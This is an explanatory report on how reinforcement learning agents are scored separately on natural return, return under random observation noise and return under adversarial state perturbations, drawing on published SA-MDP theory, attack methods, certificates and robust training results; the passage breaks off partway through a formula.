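# Why reinforcement learning measures ordinary reward, tolerance of observation noise and adversarial robustness separately

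## Three ways to score the same agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent might steer a car, play a video game or move the joints of a robot. It chooses each action from an observation, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings. Observations can be wrong because sensors pick up noise, or because someone who wants the agent to fail may alter the readings. Researchers therefore score a trained agent separately on the reward it earns when its observations are accurate, when they contain random errors, and when they contain errors chosen by an adversary.

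Two agents show how far these scores can diverge. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained both to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for moving forward and observes its own body through 17 numbers. The "vanilla" agent learned only to maximise reward, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method. Training for the other agent, SA-PPO, also included a smoothness penalty, which punishes a policy for acting differently on similar observations. Errors in the observations could change each of the 17 numbers by at most 0.15 after rescaling.

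The vanilla agent scored 7117 with accurate observations, 5486 under random noise and −660 against an adversary trained by reinforcement learning to lower its score. SA-PPO's corresponding scores were 3632, 3619 and 3028. The vanilla agent earned almost twice as much as SA-PPO with accurate observations and about 50% more under noise, but the adversary could make it run backwards. SA-PPO lost only 17% of its score to the same kind of adversary.

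The exact sizes of these gaps should not carry much weight. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports newer scores for the same two methods. With accurate observations, the vanilla agent scored 5048 and SA-PPO 4780, a gap of 268 points, compared with 3485 for the 2021 agents. Under random noise, SA-PPO scored higher, 4983 to 4463. The vanilla agent again collapsed under attack, with a lowest score of −213, compared with 1443 for SA-PPO. *RobustRLlib*, a benchmark library from October 2026, still uses the limit of 0.15 for HalfCheetah.

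### States, observations and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in a state $s$, a full description of the situation. The agent takes an action $a$ and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in state $s$. The return is the total reward over an episode. Theorists usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, but the HalfCheetah scores above are undiscounted totals.

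In an ordinary MDP, the agent observes the true state. When observations can be wrong, the policy acts on the observation, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car with an error in its GPS coordinates. The car plans a route that would be safe from its reported position, but it hits a wall because it is somewhere else.

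Natural return is the expected return when the policy receives the true state:

$$J_{\text{nat}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t).$$

For noisy return, a random error $\eta_t$ from a stated distribution enters the observation:

$$J_{\text{noise}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\eta_t).$$

For worst-case return, an adversary $\nu$ replaces each true state with a false one, and the score is the lowest that any permitted adversary can force:

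$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\min_{\nu:\,\nu(s)\in B(s)}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid \nu(s_t)).$$

The set $B(s)$ contains the false observations that the adversary may use in state $s$. In the HalfCheetah tests, these are all the observations in which each of the 17 coordinates is within the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon = 0.15$, of its true value. Without such a limit the problem would be trivial, because an adversary could completely hide the state from the agent. An MDP with such an adversary is called a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). The next section covers its mathematics.

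The noise $\eta_t$ is drawn independently of the policy, whereas the minimum in the third formula is taken over adversaries tailored to that policy. The minimum also covers the whole episode, so the adversary can do less damage now to steer the agent somewhere worse later. Noisy return also depends on the noise distribution. The 2021 experiment used uniform random noise; Gaussian noise, or noise of a different size, would have given a different score.

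Noisy return can be described with an older model, the partially observable MDP (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent receives an observation $x$ with a fixed probability $O(x \mid s)$ given the state $s$ (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*). This covers a sensor with stable noise, but not an adversary who picks the errors after studying the policy.

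### The order among the three returns

Take a memoryless policy, one that acts on the current observation alone, and noise that never leaves $B(s)$. The worst-case return of that policy cannot exceed its noisy return. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for a fixed policy, the value of each state under the strongest adversary satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

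The adversary picks the allowed observation $\hat s$ that leads to the lowest total reward from this step onward. Random noise replaces the minimum over $\hat s$ in this equation with an average, which is never below the minimum of the same numbers. Applying this inequality at each step, from the last back to the first, shows that the full return under random noise is never below the return under the adversary. Natural return is never below the adversarial return either, because the adversary can always leave the observation unchanged.

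Scores under random noise and under an adversary can differ greatly. Suppose 99% of the observations in $B(s)$ lead to an action worth 10, and the other 1% to an action worth −100. Uniform noise lowers the agent's average only to 8.9, but an adversary always picks an observation from the 1%, so the agent gets −100 every time.

Both conditions on the inequality matter. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it occasionally produces an error larger than the budget allows, and such an error can do more harm than any permitted adversary. An agent with memory can compare successive observations and may learn to correct for a fixed rule of distortion, whereas fresh random errors would leave it uncertain. For such an agent, the inequality is guaranteed to hold only if the adversary can also use the past.

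Noisy return and natural return stand in no fixed order. Averaging the policy's choices over the noise gives

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\pi(a\mid s+\eta)\big],$$

which is just another policy in the original MDP. If $\pi$ was already optimal there, $\pi_\eta$ can at best equal it, so noise cannot help. If $\pi$ was imperfect, $\pi_\eta$ may happen to be better.

Trained agents do sometimes score higher when noise is added to their observations. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a vanilla PPO agent on Humanoid, a simulated walking body, went from 5271 to 5648 under uniform noise. Its natural score varied a great deal between episodes, though, with a standard deviation of 1074 over 50 of them. The 2021 tests give clearer cases. SA-PPO rose from 4292 to 4986 on Ant, a four-legged walker, and from 4487 to 4867 on Walker2d, where the standard deviations were only 61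 and 39. Such a rise mostly shows that training had not found the best policy, and it is not evidence that the agent copes well with errors.

Which of two policies ranks higher can depend on the score used, as it did on HalfCheetah, and a rule designed for the worst case may do poorly in ordinary conditions. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested agents that pick the action with the best worst-case value over all the states they might be in. On small grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, most of the robustness came from this rule, but it could be overly cautious when there was no attacker.

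### Attacks

Work on attacking trained agents began in 2017, when Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method, already used against image classifiers, to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. The method computes how each pixel affects the policy's preference for its top-ranked action, then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that weakens that preference. Huang and colleagues tested it on four Atari games and three training algorithms. In many cases a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Storing the image in the usual 8 bits would round away a change that small. The same year, Jernej Kos and Dawn Song independently compared adversarial changes with random noise in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*.

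For large tasks nobody can compute the minimum in the definition of worst-case return exactly. Researchers run attacks instead and record the attack return, the score under one particular adversary. The attacks that recur in this literature differ mainly in what the attacker optimises:

- A random attack adds uniform noise within the budget and optimises nothing.
- A critic-based attack uses the agent's own learned estimate of how good each action is, the critic, and follows its gradient to an observation that triggers a low-value action.
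- A maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the policy's action the most, whether or not the new action is costly.
- A robust Sarsa (RS) attack first trains a separate critic for the finished policy, with a penalty that keeps the critic's estimates stable, and then proceeds like a critic-based attack.
- A learned adversary is a second reinforcement learning agent whose reward is the negative of the victim's.

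Only the learned adversary plans ahead. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call step-by-step attackers "myopic" because they try to stop the agent from taking the best action at each moment, whereas a planner would lead it into a bad situation several steps later. Their own attack, PA-AD, is a learned adversary with two parts. One learns in which direction to push the policy's behaviour, and the other computes the false observation that pushes it furthest in that direction. The adversary that Zhang and colleagues used in their 2021 experiment, called SA-RL in later papers, learns the false observations directly and needs no access to the inside of the victim's network.

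The table below gives HalfCheetah scores at a budget of 0.15. The PA-AD scores for the 2021 agents come from Sun and colleagues, who attacked the agents again.

| Condition | Vanilla PPO, 2021 | SA-PPO, 2021 | Vanilla PPO, 2025 | SA-PPO, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate observations | 7117 | 3632 | 5048 | 4780 |
| Random | 5486 | 3619 | 4463 | 4983 |
| Critic-based | 5761 | 3589 | 3281 | 5035 |
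| Maximal action difference | 1836 | 3624 | 918 | 3759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 489 | 3283 | 1049 | 2727 |
| Learned adversary (SA-RL) | −660 | 3028 | −213 | 1443 |
| Learned adversary (PA-AD) | −356 | 2512 | −69 | 1511 |

The critic-based attack did no more harm to the 2021 vanilla agent than random noise did. The known reason is that PPO's critic learns how good a state is but not how good each action would be in that state, so it is a poor guide to which mistake would do the most harm. Anyone who stopped testing at this attack would have concluded that the agent was fairly robust.

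### Why attacks and certificates bracket the worst case

Worst-case return is the lowest return that any allowed attack can cause, so the return under a particular attack is an upper bound on it, apart from sampling error from averaging a limited number of episodes. A low return under attack proves that the agent is vulnerable, but a high return doesn't prove that it is robust, because the attack may have been weak.

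Because training results vary so much between runs, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per method and selected the one with median robustness. They then trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each selected agent and kept the lowest score. Even so, PA-AD later reduced SA-PPO's score on HalfCheetah from 3028 to 2512, so the first figure overstated the agent's worst-case return by at least about 500 points. The drop was larger on Ant, where SA-PPO scored 2511 against the earlier learned adversary and −1296 against PA-AD.

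Newer attacks are not always stronger, so the sensible estimate of an agent's worst case is the lowest score from any attack. The older adversary reduced the vanilla HalfCheetah agent's score to −660, while the newer one reduced it only to −356. An attack with a sound theory can also be weak in practice. SA-RL would find the worst case if its training succeeded completely, but on the Atari game Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, it left a vanilla agent with 20 of its 21 points. PA-AD reduced the same agent's score to −21, the lowest the game allows. Recent papers such as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) accordingly have separate columns for natural return, random noise, each attack and the worst result.

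A certificate approaches from below. It is a proven number under which no adversary within the budget can push the return. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, introduced certificates of this kind for total reward, which gives

$$\text{certificate}\;\le\;J_{\text{worst}}(\pi)\;\le\;\text{attack return}.$$

When the certified lower bound equals the return measured under attack, the worst-case return is known. Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods on two Atari games and two smaller tasks, then attacked them. The measured scores never fell below the certificates, and for their tightest bound the gap was zero over a wide range of attack budgets. They also found methods with the same return under attack but very different certificates. A lower certificate could mean that the attack missed a weakness or that the bound is loose, and the scores alone are not enough to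 determine which.

Certificates are hard to compare with the HalfCheetah table. They usually hold for a smoothed version of the policy, which adds random noise to its input before acting and can have a different natural return from the original. The error budget may also be defined differently. Wu and colleagues limit the error at each step, while *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) limits the combined size of all errors in an episode. The same $\varepsilon$ describes a much weaker adversary under the second definition, because an attacker who uses the whole budget at one step has none left for the rest of the episode.

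### Observation errors and other disturbances

"Robust" has several meanings in reinforcement learning, and a claim about one kind of robustness says little about the others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the common goal as

$$\max_\pi\min_U J(\pi,U),$$

where $U$ is whatever is uncertain: the observed state, the action, the transition probabilities or the reward. This report concerns the observed state.

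In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are uncertain. The agent sees the true state, but its actions may have different effects than they did in training, for example because a robot's limbs are heavier or the floor is more slippery. This is what "robust reinforcement learning" means in much of the literature. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it in terms of disturbances to transitions and rewards. An agent can be robust in this sense without having received a false observation.

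Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the policy's action at that step, while a change in the dynamics alters the next state directly. A smoother policy is therefore a natural defence against false observations, because an error that leaves the action unchanged has no effect. It doesn't offer the same protection against changes in the dynamics, such as a slippery floor.

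An agent's actions can also be disturbed. The agent sees and decides correctly, but a worn motor or an attacker changes the action. Corrupted rewards cause harm mostly during training, when the agent learns the wrong goal from them, so benchmarks such as *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) test reward attacks during and after training as separate conditions.

The three returns measure a finished policy that encounters observation errors only during testing, but noise can also occur during training. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work by Glossop and colleagues, who found that even low observation noise during training did far more harm than the same noise at evaluation alone. In the paper's own experiments, mild observation noise during training badly impaired soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, on two hard simulated tasks,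 quadruped running and humanoid walking. Action noise caused a noticeable drop only at higher levels, but the two noise scales are not directly comparable because action noise passes through the body's physics before it affects the next state.

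## The view that the three scores pose different problems

The main argument for separate scores is mathematical. Each score belongs to a different kind of decision problem, and a good solution to one can be a bad solution to another. An agent that observes the true state faces a Markov decision process (MDP). If the MDP has finitely many states and actions, some policy that uses neither randomness nor memory is best from every starting state. An agent whose observations carry random errors with known probabilities faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP). It usually needs memory, because a series of unreliable readings is better evidence of the true state than a single one. An agent whose observations come from an adversary who has studied its policy faces a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). The best policy may then have to act at random, and there may be no policy that is best from every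 starting state.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the SA-MDP in 2020 and proved these last two results with one small example.

### One example, three scores

The example has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. A1 keeps the agent in place, and A2 moves it to the next state, with S1 following S3. The agent earns 1 for leaving S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. (Misprints in the paper's list of transitions contradict its list of rewards, but its reported values fit these rules.) The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may report any state as any other.

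With accurate observations, the best policy leaves S1 and stays when in S2 or S3. It earns a reward at every step, so its natural return is 100 from every state. The adversary can cut this to 0 by reporting S2 when the agent is in S1, so that it stays and earns nothing, and reporting S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so that it leaves and earns nothing. A policy that ignores its observations and chooses between staying and leaving with equal probability at every step earns 50 with or without the adversary.

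The table compares five policies. Each cell lists the returns from S1, S2 and S3. "10% random" means that a faulty sensor replaces one observation in ten with a state drawn uniformly at random. The two noise columns and the row for the weighted coin come from a separate calculation using the same rules, not from the paper.

| Policy | Accurate | 10% random | All random | Strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
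| Leave S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 96.6, 96.6, 96.6 | 55.2, 55.9, 55.6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always leave | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 | 33.7, 33.0, 33.3 |
| Fair coin | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Weighted coin (stay 90% of the time) | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 |

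The first policy loses only 3.4 points when a tenth of its observations are random. It keeps more than half its return even when all of them are random and carry no information. It then reads S2 or S3 two-thirds of the time and stays, which is the right action in two of the three states. The adversary does far more harm than fully random observations because it makes the agent choose the wrong action every time.

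Random noise also requires a different policy than accurate observations do, although the difference is small here. If an agent has stayed in S2 for several steps and suddenly reads S1, it should ignore the reading, since staying cannot have moved it. The first policy has no memory, so it acts on the reading and leaves S2. Such mistakes account for most of the 3.4 points.

### Why fixed probabilities cannot describe the adversary

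A POMDP's observation probabilities are fixed, but an adversary's reports change with the policy. Suppose a designer records what the adversary reports to the first policy and treats it as a fixed property of the sensor, so that S1 always reads as S2, and S2 and S3 always read as S1. The agent's best policy is then to leave when it reads S2 and stay when it reads S1, which earns the full 100 again. But an adversary facing this new policy can report S1 and S2 truthfully, and S3 as S2. The agent then stays in S1 and leaves S2 and S3, so its return falls back to 0, even though its policy is optimal for the POMDP the designer solved.

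Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, draw the same distinction for teams of agents. If the adversary's behaviour is fixed, the team faces a POMDP with several agents. If the adversary also relabels the states one-to-one, the team faces an ordinary game with full information, because each false reading still identifies the true state. Neither result applies to an adversary that adapts to the team's policies.

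### Finding the strongest adversary

The attacker's side of the problem is much easier than the agent's. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions are the false observations it may show, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. If the adversary shows $\hat s$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

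The guarantees for MDPs therefore help the attacker. Against a fixed memoryless policy, there is always a single adversary that does the most harm possible from every state, and it needs neither randomness nor memory.

The Bellman equation for the strongest adversary, given in the previous section, can also be used to compute this harm. The algorithm starts with a value of 0 for every state, applies the equation to each state in turn, and repeats these sweeps until the values stop changing. Zhang and colleagues proved that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, about 460 sweeps are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold.

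In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), McMahan, Wu and colleagues extend this to attackers who can also change the true state, the agent's action or its reward. They divide each time step into four substeps, one for each kind of interference, and again obtain an MDP. Its size grows only polynomially with the size of the original task, so an attacker who knows the task and the policy can compute the best attack efficiently. Anyone can therefore also compute a given policy's worst-case return if the task is small enough.

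### No policy need be best from every state

In an MDP, for any random policy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state. The three-state example shows that this fails in an SA-MDP. Six of the eight deterministic memoryless policies stay on some readings and leave on others, so the adversary can always trigger the wrong action and hold the return at 0. The other two are "always stay" and "always leave", and neither matches the fair coin from every state. Always staying earns 0 from S1, and always leaving earns about 33 from each state.

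Each deterministic policy does worse than the coin from at least one state, but not necessarily from every state. Always staying, for example, earns twice as much as the coin from S2 and S3.

Allowing random policies does not restore a single best policy either. A single best policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, because always staying earns that much. It would therefore have to stay on every reading the adversary might show in those states, which in this example means all three readings. But then it would never leave S1 and would earn 0 from there, whereas choosing by a fair coin flip earns 50.

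The theorem proves that a conflict can exist, but not how large it is. How much the conflict matters in practice depends on which states the adversary can confuse. The paper's example is extreme because the adversary can make the observations worthless. In a milder version, which is not in the paper, the adversary can confuse only S1 with S2. There is still no best policy, because a policy that earns 100 from S2 gets stuck in S1. But a policy that leaves whenever it observes S1 or S2 and stays in S3 earns at least 99 from every state. If the adversary can confuse only S2 with S3, where the right action is the same, the conflict disappears.

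Han and colleagues avoid the conflict by averaging over starting states. Their "robust agent policy" maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\tilde V_\pi(s_0)\big],$$

where $\tilde V_\pi(s_0)$ is the worst-case value from starting state $s_0$. They proved that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. If the three states in the example are equally likely at the start, the winner among memoryless policies is "always stay", with an average of 66.7. It still earns nothing from S1, which is hard to accept if a start in S1 is the dangerous case.

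The best policy for worst-case return can therefore depend on where the agent is likely to start, unlike the best policy for natural return. Benchmarks such as HalfCheetah fix the distribution of starting positions, so researchers who use them have already chosen one, usually without discussing it.

### A bound on the loss

Zhang and colleagues also showed that an adversary can do little harm to a policy that acts almost the same on true and false observations. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the natural value of a state and $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ its value under the strongest adversary, then

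$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The proof treats the attacked agent as following a different policy that does in each state what the original policy would do on the false observation. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this policy the "worst-case policy". An older theorem limits how far the returns of two policies can differ if their action probabilities are close, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to the original and worst-case policies.

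The bound limits how much return a policy can lose under attack, but it does not guarantee that the return is high. A policy that ignores its observations has a distance of 0, so an adversary cannot lower its return by changing them, but that return may already be low. An agent that always stays in S1 is perfectly robust in this sense and earns 0. A walking robot that kept its joints locked regardless of its sensor readings would be equally robust. A small gap between natural and worst-case return is therefore a good sign only if the natural return is good.

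The bound is also very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, while the most that any policy can lose is 100. The bound is therefore informative only when the action probabilities shift by less than about half a percentage point. Researchers have mainly used it to justify training policies that change little between nearby observations.

SA-PPO's smoothness penalty comes from this argument. In PPO for continuous control, a neural network outputs an average action $\mu(s)$, and the agent draws its actual action from a normal distribution around it with covariance $\Sigma$. For two such distributions with the same covariance, a standard inequality bounds the total variation distance by a function of the distance between their averages. The penalty is

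$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

For each state the agent visits, the algorithm looks for the permitted observation that changes the average action the most. Plain gradient search cannot start from the true state, because the gradient is zero there. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or used convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on the change. The theorem concerns the worst state, whereas the penalty adds up the changes across the states visited in training. A low penalty does not guarantee a small loss, because the agent may behave erratically in a state it rarely visited.

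Too strong a penalty pushes the agent towards ignoring its observations. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The natural score was 3705 with the weight they selected, 0.03, but 1436 with a weight of 1.0.

### A weakness without a neural network

Many attacks exploit the fact that a small change in a neural network's input can cause a large change in its output. This is not the only weakness, since the 2021 paper gives an example of a vulnerable agent that uses no network. If it were, a smoother network would be enough to fix it, and worst-case return would mostly measure the quality of the network.

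The agent moves around a small grid of cells. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and each encounter with a trap gives a reward of −1. The policy is a table with one entry per cell. Zhang and colleagues computed it exactly by policy iteration, a standard method for solving small MDPs. With accurate observations, the agent walks to the target. The adversary may report one of the four neighbouring cells instead of the true one, which is enough to drive the agent into a trap repeatedly and keep it from ever reaching the target.

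The paper gives the agent's reward in this case as minus infinity. This must be an undiscounted total, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 at every step adds up to only −10.

The policy solves the MDP correctly, picking the right action for every cell. But neighbouring cells sometimes need different actions, and taking the wrong one next to a trap loses a lot of reward. Zhang and colleagues call this an intrinsic weakness of the policy, rather than of the network that represents it. Forcing the policy to act alike in neighbouring cells would remove the adversary's influence, but it could also stop the agent from turning where it needs to.

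However, an error of one cell is large in such a small grid, where it can be the whole distance between a safe path and a trap. The example shows that exact planning does not protect an agent from false observations, but it doesn't show that errors of the size used on HalfCheetah often hide information the agent needs. On Atari games, where the permitted changes to the image are tiny, Zhang and colleagues themselves expect most of the weakness to come from the network.

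### Memory and training against a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues then reversed the gridworld problem by fixing the adversary and looking for the agent's best response. A fixed adversary shows each false observation with a fixed probability given the true state, $O(\hat s\mid s)=\nu(\hat s\mid s)$, so the task becomes a POMDP, which existing software can solve if it is small.

The solver produced a controller with eight internal states. At each step the internal state determines the action, and the next observation determines which internal state follows. The states act as a memory of where the agent might have been and which way it moved. A single reading leaves several cells possible, but combining it with this memory can rule out most of them. The controller avoided the traps and earned almost the full reward.

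However, the controller's score is only an attack return. An adversary designed against the controller might do more harm, just as truthful reports defeated the designer's reply in the three-state example.

No solver of this kind can handle HalfCheetah. For larger tasks, Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), in which two neural networks learn against each other:

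1. The algorithm holds the adversary fixed and collects a batch of steps in which the agent acts on the adversary's false observations.
2. It uses PPO to update the agent on this batch.
3. It holds the agent fixed and collects another batch. The adversary now observes the true state and proposes a change to it, which the algorithm clips to the perturbation budget.
4. It uses PPO to update the adversary, and starts again.

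In each loop, the agent takes a step towards solving a POMDP and the adversary takes a step towards solving an MDP. They alternate before either has finished, and in all the experiments each made one update per turn. This prevents the agent from settling on a response to a single outdated attack, but no theorem guarantees that the process ends at the best policy. Training did become stable in the experiments, although it took 5 million steps on three of the four tasks, compared with 2 million for a vanilla agent.

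Earlier researchers had also trained agents on attacked observations, with poor results. They mostly used critic-based attacks, which are often weak. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO agent on Walker2d and attacked its observations in half of the training steps. It scored −11 even with accurate observations, while the vanilla agent scored 4620. A later version of this baseline learned to walk and scored 4058 with accurate observations, but 733 under the strongest attack.

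For ATLA's agent, Zhang and colleagues tried both an ordinary network and an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. The LSTM version had the higher worst score on all four tasks, but memory alone was not enough. An LSTM agent trained without an adversary fell to −886 on HalfCheetah, below the vanilla agent's −660. An agent trained this way sees only accurate observations, so it gains nothing by learning to rely on them less.

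### Does memory restore a best policy?

The 2020 paper left open whether a policy with memory could be best from every state. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) used the same three-state example to prove that it need not be.

A best policy would still have to earn the full 100 from S2 and S3, and more than 0 from S1. Suppose the agent starts in S1 and the adversary reports truthfully. To earn anything, the agent must leave at some point. Until the first step at which it might leave, it has always read S1 and stayed. If the agent is really in S3, an adversary can produce the same history by reporting S1 at every step. Because the histories are identical, memory can't help the agent tell the two states apart, so it has some chance of leaving S3. Leaving loses reward, so the agent earns less than 100 from there.

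The difficulty disappears once the distribution of starting states is fixed. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that a best policy with memory then always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. This policy is also one side of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by deviating alone. For instance, an agent that knows it starts in S1 can leave once and then stay for ever, which earns 100. It doesn't need to look at any observations, so the adversary cannot affect it. The same plan earns 99 from S2 but 0 from S3.

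Memory can help even when the starting state is unknown. Consider an agent that chooses one of three plans at random before it starts: never leave, leave once and then stay, or leave twice and then stay. From any state, one plan earns nothing and the other two earn 99 or 100, so the average is about 66.3. The best guarantee without memory is about 61, from the weighted coin in the table. An adversary can report the same state at every step, and this reduces any memoryless policy to a coin with fixed odds. (Neither guarantee appears in the papers, but both follow from the rules of the example.)

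Memory doesn't always favour the agent, because the adversary can use it too. Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed a game in which the agent acts, receives a possibly false report of the resulting state, and acts again. The game was worth 0.25 to the agent when neither side had memory, and 0 when both did. With memory, the adversary could adapt its report to the agent's first action, and this outweighed whatever the agent gained from its own memory.

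The result was the opposite in the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. From the game's usual start, the agent could play a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen, so false observations had no effect. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore started the game at random from one of two positions that the adversary could make look alike. The value of the game was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 with an adversary when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did. Giving both sides memory recovered almost 60% of the loss. The test covered only 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames.

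### How hard the best defence is to compute

Kaplowitz and colleagues obtained these values with the first algorithm that approximates such equilibria with memory. The algorithm splits each step in two, so that the adversary first chooses a report and the agent then chooses an action. It then applies a solver for games in which only one player sees the true state. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game and stops when they are close enough.

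The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, and so does the running time. On randomly generated games, four-step games took 0.08 seconds on average and eight-step games took 52 seconds. A ten-step game with 3.1 million states took about 37 minutes, and an episode of HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps. Freeway took only 2 seconds because many of its histories lead to equivalent situations that the program could merge.

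McMahan and colleagues showed that even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, including when the agent and the attacker are both memoryless. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find such a defence in polynomial time for every task. They argue that the agent's task is hard even against a single known attack, because it is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and POMDPs are NP-hard to solve approximately.

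This result separates natural return from the other two scores, but not noisy return from worst-case return. Random noise with known probabilities also produces a POMDP, so the best policy for noisy return can be just as hard to find.

False observations cause the difficulty. McMahan and colleagues can compute the best defence in polynomial time if the attacker can alter actions, true states or rewards but not what the agent observes. The agent then always knows the current state, so it can plan backwards from the end of the task, assuming the worst interference at each step. The agent in a robust MDP has a similar advantage because it also sees the true state.

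NP-hardness concerns the hardest tasks, and some tasks have an easy defence. McMahan and colleagues built a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava in which the attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. The policy that was best without an attack earned 3 when there was none and −100 when the attacker falsified its observations. The defended policy earned 3 with or without the attacker, because it took a path between the two regions and never entered either.

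## The view that small worst-case errors are the wrong test

Researchers usually measure worst-case return by letting an adversary change every coordinate by up to the same small amount, a rule borrowed from work on image classifiers. Critics object that this rule does not reflect the errors agents meet in use or what a person would call a small change. An agent trained against such an adversary may therefore remain fragile, or become more so.

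In the Atari game Pong, for example, a light ball moves across a darker background. If the whole picture moves one pixel to the left, a person will hardly notice, but some pixels at the edge of the ball switch from the ball's colour to the background's, which is a large change for a single pixel. A budget of 1/255, which one well-known Atari defence uses, excludes this shift because it lets each pixel change by only one grey level out of 256. A budget large enough to allow the shift would also let the adversary erase the ball by changing its pixels to the background's colour.

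### Ordinary image changes in Atari games

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on six ordinary image changes:

- Brightness and contrast: each pixel value $s$ becomes $\alpha s+\beta$.
- Blur: each pixel takes the median value of the 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 block around it.
- Rotation: the picture turns by between 1.4 and 5 degrees.
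- Shift: the picture moves by one or two pixels.
- Perspective: the picture tilts slightly, so that its corners move by at most one to three pixels.
- Compression: the picture loses fine detail and gains the blocky artefacts familiar from JPEG files.

Each change follows a fixed rule, so applying it requires no knowledge of the agent's policy. Korkmaz measured the harm as

$$I=\frac{C-D}{C-M},$$

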